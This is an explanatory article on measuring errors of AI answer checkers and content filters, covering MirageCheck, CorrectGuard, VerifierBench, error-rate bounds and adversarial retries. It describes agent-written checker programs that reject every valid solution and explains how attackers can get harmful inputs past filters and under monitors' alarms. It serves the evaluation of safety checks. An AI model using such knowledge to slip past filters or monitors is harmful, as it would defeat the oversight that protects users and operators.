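Averaged over the 30 settings, the checkers approved 71.0% of the wrong answers and rejected about 19% of the right ones, so they erred less than four times as often on wrong answers as on right ones. The odds of an error, which are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, were about 11 times higher on wrong answers. After a statistical adjustment of the individual decisions, Jin and colleagues estimated that the odds were 56.2 times higher, which doesn't mean that errors were 56 times as likely.

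A checker can have a high odds ratio without sharing the model's blind spots. If it ignored the answers and approved 80% of them at random, it would err on 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, for an odds ratio of 16. Jin and colleagues therefore had all six models judge the same 20,394 wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to approve its own errors than the other models' errors, with adjusted odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher.

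Part of this could be a model's general tendency to favor its own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. Three of the six models showed this pattern individually, with 95% confidence intervals wholly above zero. The results for the other three were compatible with no difference.

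People may trust an approved answer more than they should. Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its checker has the average error rates above. The checker approves about 326 right answers and 426 wrong ones, so approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 40% to only 43%.

### Turning a disagreement into a test

When Jin and colleagues hid 1,503 wrong answers from a model and had it solve the questions again, this usually did not expose the error. The second attempt was correct in only 8.3% of cases, and in about three quarters it repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it.

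They then built MirageCheck, which uses the second answer to decide what to look for in the picture. It applies only to answers that the checker has approved:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the approved answer.
2. Without seeing the picture, it turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question could be which side the shadow is on.
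3. A fresh session receives the picture and the neutral question but neither answer, and records what it finds.
4. The model matches this observation to one of the two answers without knowing which was the original. The approval stands only if the observation supports the original.

Across the 30 settings, false acceptances fell from 71.0% to 44.8% of wrong answers, but false rejections rose from about 19% to 36% of right answers. In the example with 1,000 questions, approved answers would now be right 49% of the time, up from 43%, which is still a poor basis for a diagnosis.

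On one collection, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) from 56.4% to 64.2%. When Jin and colleagues instead withdrew the same number of approvals at random, balanced accuracy fell to 55.3%, so the improvement did not come merely from rejecting more answers. The method needed about nine model calls per question, and it cannot help when the answer depends on something outside the picture, such as a patient's history.

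False acceptances can accumulate if a model uses a checker's verdicts to revise its work. In a five-round test, the ordinary checker approved a wrong answer at least once in 87.7% of the cases that began with a wrong answer. MirageCheck reduced this to 42.7%, but final accuracy rose only from 38.6% to 41.3%, since the model must still find the right answer after a wrong one is blocked.

### A second model that judges the filter

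When privacy rules forbid staff from reading users' inputs, operators of a content filter can count how many inputs it blocks but cannot look for its mistakes. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes training a separate model to estimate whether each verdict is correct. This model receives the user's input and the filter's verdict, and needs no access to the filter's internals.

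The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the filter on 13 public collections of labelled inputs, and record whether each verdict is right.
2. Train the second model on 12 collections to predict which verdicts are right.
3. Test it on the remaining collection, and repeat until each has served as the test.
4. Rank the verdicts by their estimated chance of being right. Let those above a threshold stand, and abstain on the others, which could go to a stronger automated evaluator.

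It is sensible to test the second model on a collection it has never seen, because live inputs will differ from the training data. One of the filters, Qwen3Guard, gave wrong verdicts about 32% of the time on average. With the best ranking for a 10% error rate, about 36% of its verdicts could stand. Out of 1,000 verdicts, about 360 would stand, 36 of them wrong, and the other 640 would need another evaluator.

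The 10% is an error rate observed on test data, not an upper limit with a stated confidence like the selective-risk bounds of Geifman and El-Yaniv. An operator also cannot get 10% risk by accepting every verdict with an estimated 90% chance of being right, because the estimates were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar collections. For this pairing, estimated and actual correctness on those collections differed by about 24 percentage points on average.

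Some privacy rules also forbid a second model from reading the original text. Faulkner and colleagues tested a version that used only a scrambled numerical representation of each input. At 10% risk, it kept less than 2% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts.

### Which errors make up the 10%

The published risk counts harmful inputs admitted and harmless inputs blocked together, so the 36 wrong verdicts could all be of either kind. If 500 of the 1,000 inputs were harmful and all 36 errors were admissions, at least 7.2% of the harmful inputs would get through. If all 36 errors were blocked harmless inputs, none of the verdicts that were kept would have admitted a harmful input.

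On average across the collections, Qwen3Guard missed 46% of harmful inputs and blocked 7% of harmless ones before any abstention. Many of the errors that remain after abstention may therefore be harmful inputs it admitted, but the ranking could have removed more of one kind of error than the other. The pooled risk might also be very different for ordinary traffic, because only one of the 13 collections consists of benign inputs and most of the others contain attacks or harmful requests.

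Splitting the risk of error by verdict would not require new data. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by admitting harm, and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless. They trained a small estimator for each verdict on the filter's internal state, and reversed the verdicts that seemed likely to be wrong. In all 60 comparisons with a single estimator for both verdicts, the separate estimators agreed better with the operator's policy.

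Across six combinations of filter and dataset, the reversals caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the filter had missed. The change in the share of harmless content blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0. Another language model produced most of the reference labels by applying the policy, so these figures partly measure agreement with that model.

The error rate among "safe" verdicts would be more informative than a pooled risk, but, like the vendor's 99.995%, it would look good whenever harmful inputs are rare.

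### Checkers that reject every case

A checker can avoid false acceptances and still be useless. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents (language models that can use tools and run code) to write checking programs for 222 tasks, including software repairs and customer-service requests. Each program had to accept every valid solution to its task and reject the invalid ones, including deliberate attempts to fool it. The test had 4,993 cases that the agents never saw.

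With 19 models running in the same software, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The best overall model, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones.

In detailed records for nine models, programs that rejected every case of their task produced 88% to 96% of false rejections. In separate runs of GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs rejected every case.

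One of these programs checked whether an agent had handled a bank customer's card request properly. Its list of permitted tools omitted one that the task allowed, which only looked up past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that tool, so the program rejected them all. The agent that wrote the program had tested it on a solution without the lookup, and even that test never passed because the agent had used up its allowance for running code.

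A single valid solution would expose a checker that rejects everything. Finding subtler faults requires several valid solutions that differ in ways the task permits. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs in detail. For eight, the agent had never seen a valid solution pass in full. For the other eight, the agent had tested only solutions that happened to satisfy the program's mistaken condition.

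Invalid solutions make up 3,427 of the 4,993 cases, so a useless program that rejected every case would be 68.6% accurate. *VerifierBench* instead adds the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid ones rejected and subtracts 100, so a program that always accepts or always rejects scores zero.

This score still doesn't show which error is more common. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol (53.4 to 52.9), but its programs rejected 83.2% of invalid solutions, compared with 96.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol's. An operator mainly worried about false acceptances would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's programs despite their lower score.

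### Fixing the false acceptance rate first

Testers of biometric systems, which recognize people by their faces, fingerprints or other features, have a better way to compare them. They first choose how often a system may accept the wrong person. They then set the threshold to meet that limit and report how often the system rejects the right person.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that compares two photos of faces as part of its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. A false match means that the software takes two different people for the same person. NIST reports the share of pairs of photos of the same person that the software fails to match at a fixed false match rate, such as one in a million.

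Content filters can also be compared by first fixing the unsafe acceptance rate, then checking how many harmless inputs each filter blocks. Suppose filter P admits 5% of harmful inputs and blocks 1% of harmless ones at its vendor's threshold, while filter Q admits 1% and blocks 4%. These figures don't show which filter is better, because the vendors chose different thresholds. If P blocks 7% of harmless inputs when its threshold is adjusted to admit 1% of harmful ones, Q is better for an operator whose limit is 1%.

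GHOST's measure for image classifiers fixes the loss of correct answers and counts how many unknown objects the classifier accepts at that level. This suits an operator who cannot lose more coverage, but it does not limit the unsafe acceptance rate. An operator with a firm safety limit needs to fix that limit first, then measure the loss of correct answers.

Some checkers give only a verdict and no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. For these, testers can report both error rates as measured, with the number of cases used to calculate each.

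### How many clean tests a claim needs

A filter that admits none of its test inputs may still have an unsafe acceptance rate above zero. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three, which Tan gives for errors among accepted cases, also applies to unsafe acceptances, but the sample size must then count only inputs that the filter should reject. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 such inputs and no failures. A test with 1 million harmless inputs and 100 harmful ones supports only an upper limit of about 3%, even if the filter accepts none of the harmful inputs.

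Collecting 3,000 harmful inputs can take a lot of work. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is harmful, a random sample would need about 3 million inputs, and someone would have to label them. A single failure raises the requirement from 3,000 harmful inputs to about 4,700.

The trials must be independent, and the filter must stay fixed during the test. Three thousand slight variations on 30 requests provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate requests. If a developer repairs the filter after each failure and retests it on the same inputs, the failure count will eventually reach zero, but it will no longer measure how the filter handles new inputs.

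In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote automated checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work, and tested them on finished work that they had deliberately damaged. The tests revealed 47 faulty checks. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work, which gave an estimated upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of wrong acceptances. But the same repaired checks accepted 23.3% of work damaged by a new family of defects, almost 13 times that limit.

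### When people choose inputs to deceive the filter

Nobody in that test was searching for an input the checks would accept. A person who wants to get harmful content past a filter may try again after each refusal and keep whatever succeeds. Such a person's inputs violate two assumptions of the rule of three, that future inputs resemble the test inputs and that they don't depend on the filter's verdicts.

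Even someone who learns nothing from refusals can get past a classifier with a low average rate of unsafe acceptance, because small risks add up over many attempts, as they did for the fleet of vehicles. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Supporting the claim of a 0.1% rate takes about the same number of tests. A person who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts, and can repeat or share an input that works.

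Monitoring may not catch unsafe acceptance in time. Sandoval and Topcu added harmful content from categories absent from their estimators' training data, and gradually increased its share of the traffic. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but typically only once this content made up 11.5% of the traffic. A few carefully chosen inputs among 100,000 would presumably not trigger it. Sandoval and Topcu also state that their method does not assume an adversary.

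Testers can report results for deliberate attacks separately from results for ordinary inputs, as *VerifierBench* does. GPT-6 Astra's programs accepted 7.4% of its attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol's accepted 0.8%, though the attacks were prepared in advance and not adapted to each program. In biometrics, testers following ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing resistance to deception, report error rates for each type of attack. An average across types could hide one that nearly always succeeds, which a determined attacker would use.

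A useful report of an attack test on a content filter would state how many people tried to get past the filter, how much time and how many attempts they had, what they knew about it, and how many succeeded. If nobody succeeded, the test shows that the filter withstood that much effort, but not that the next person's chance of success is at most 3/n.
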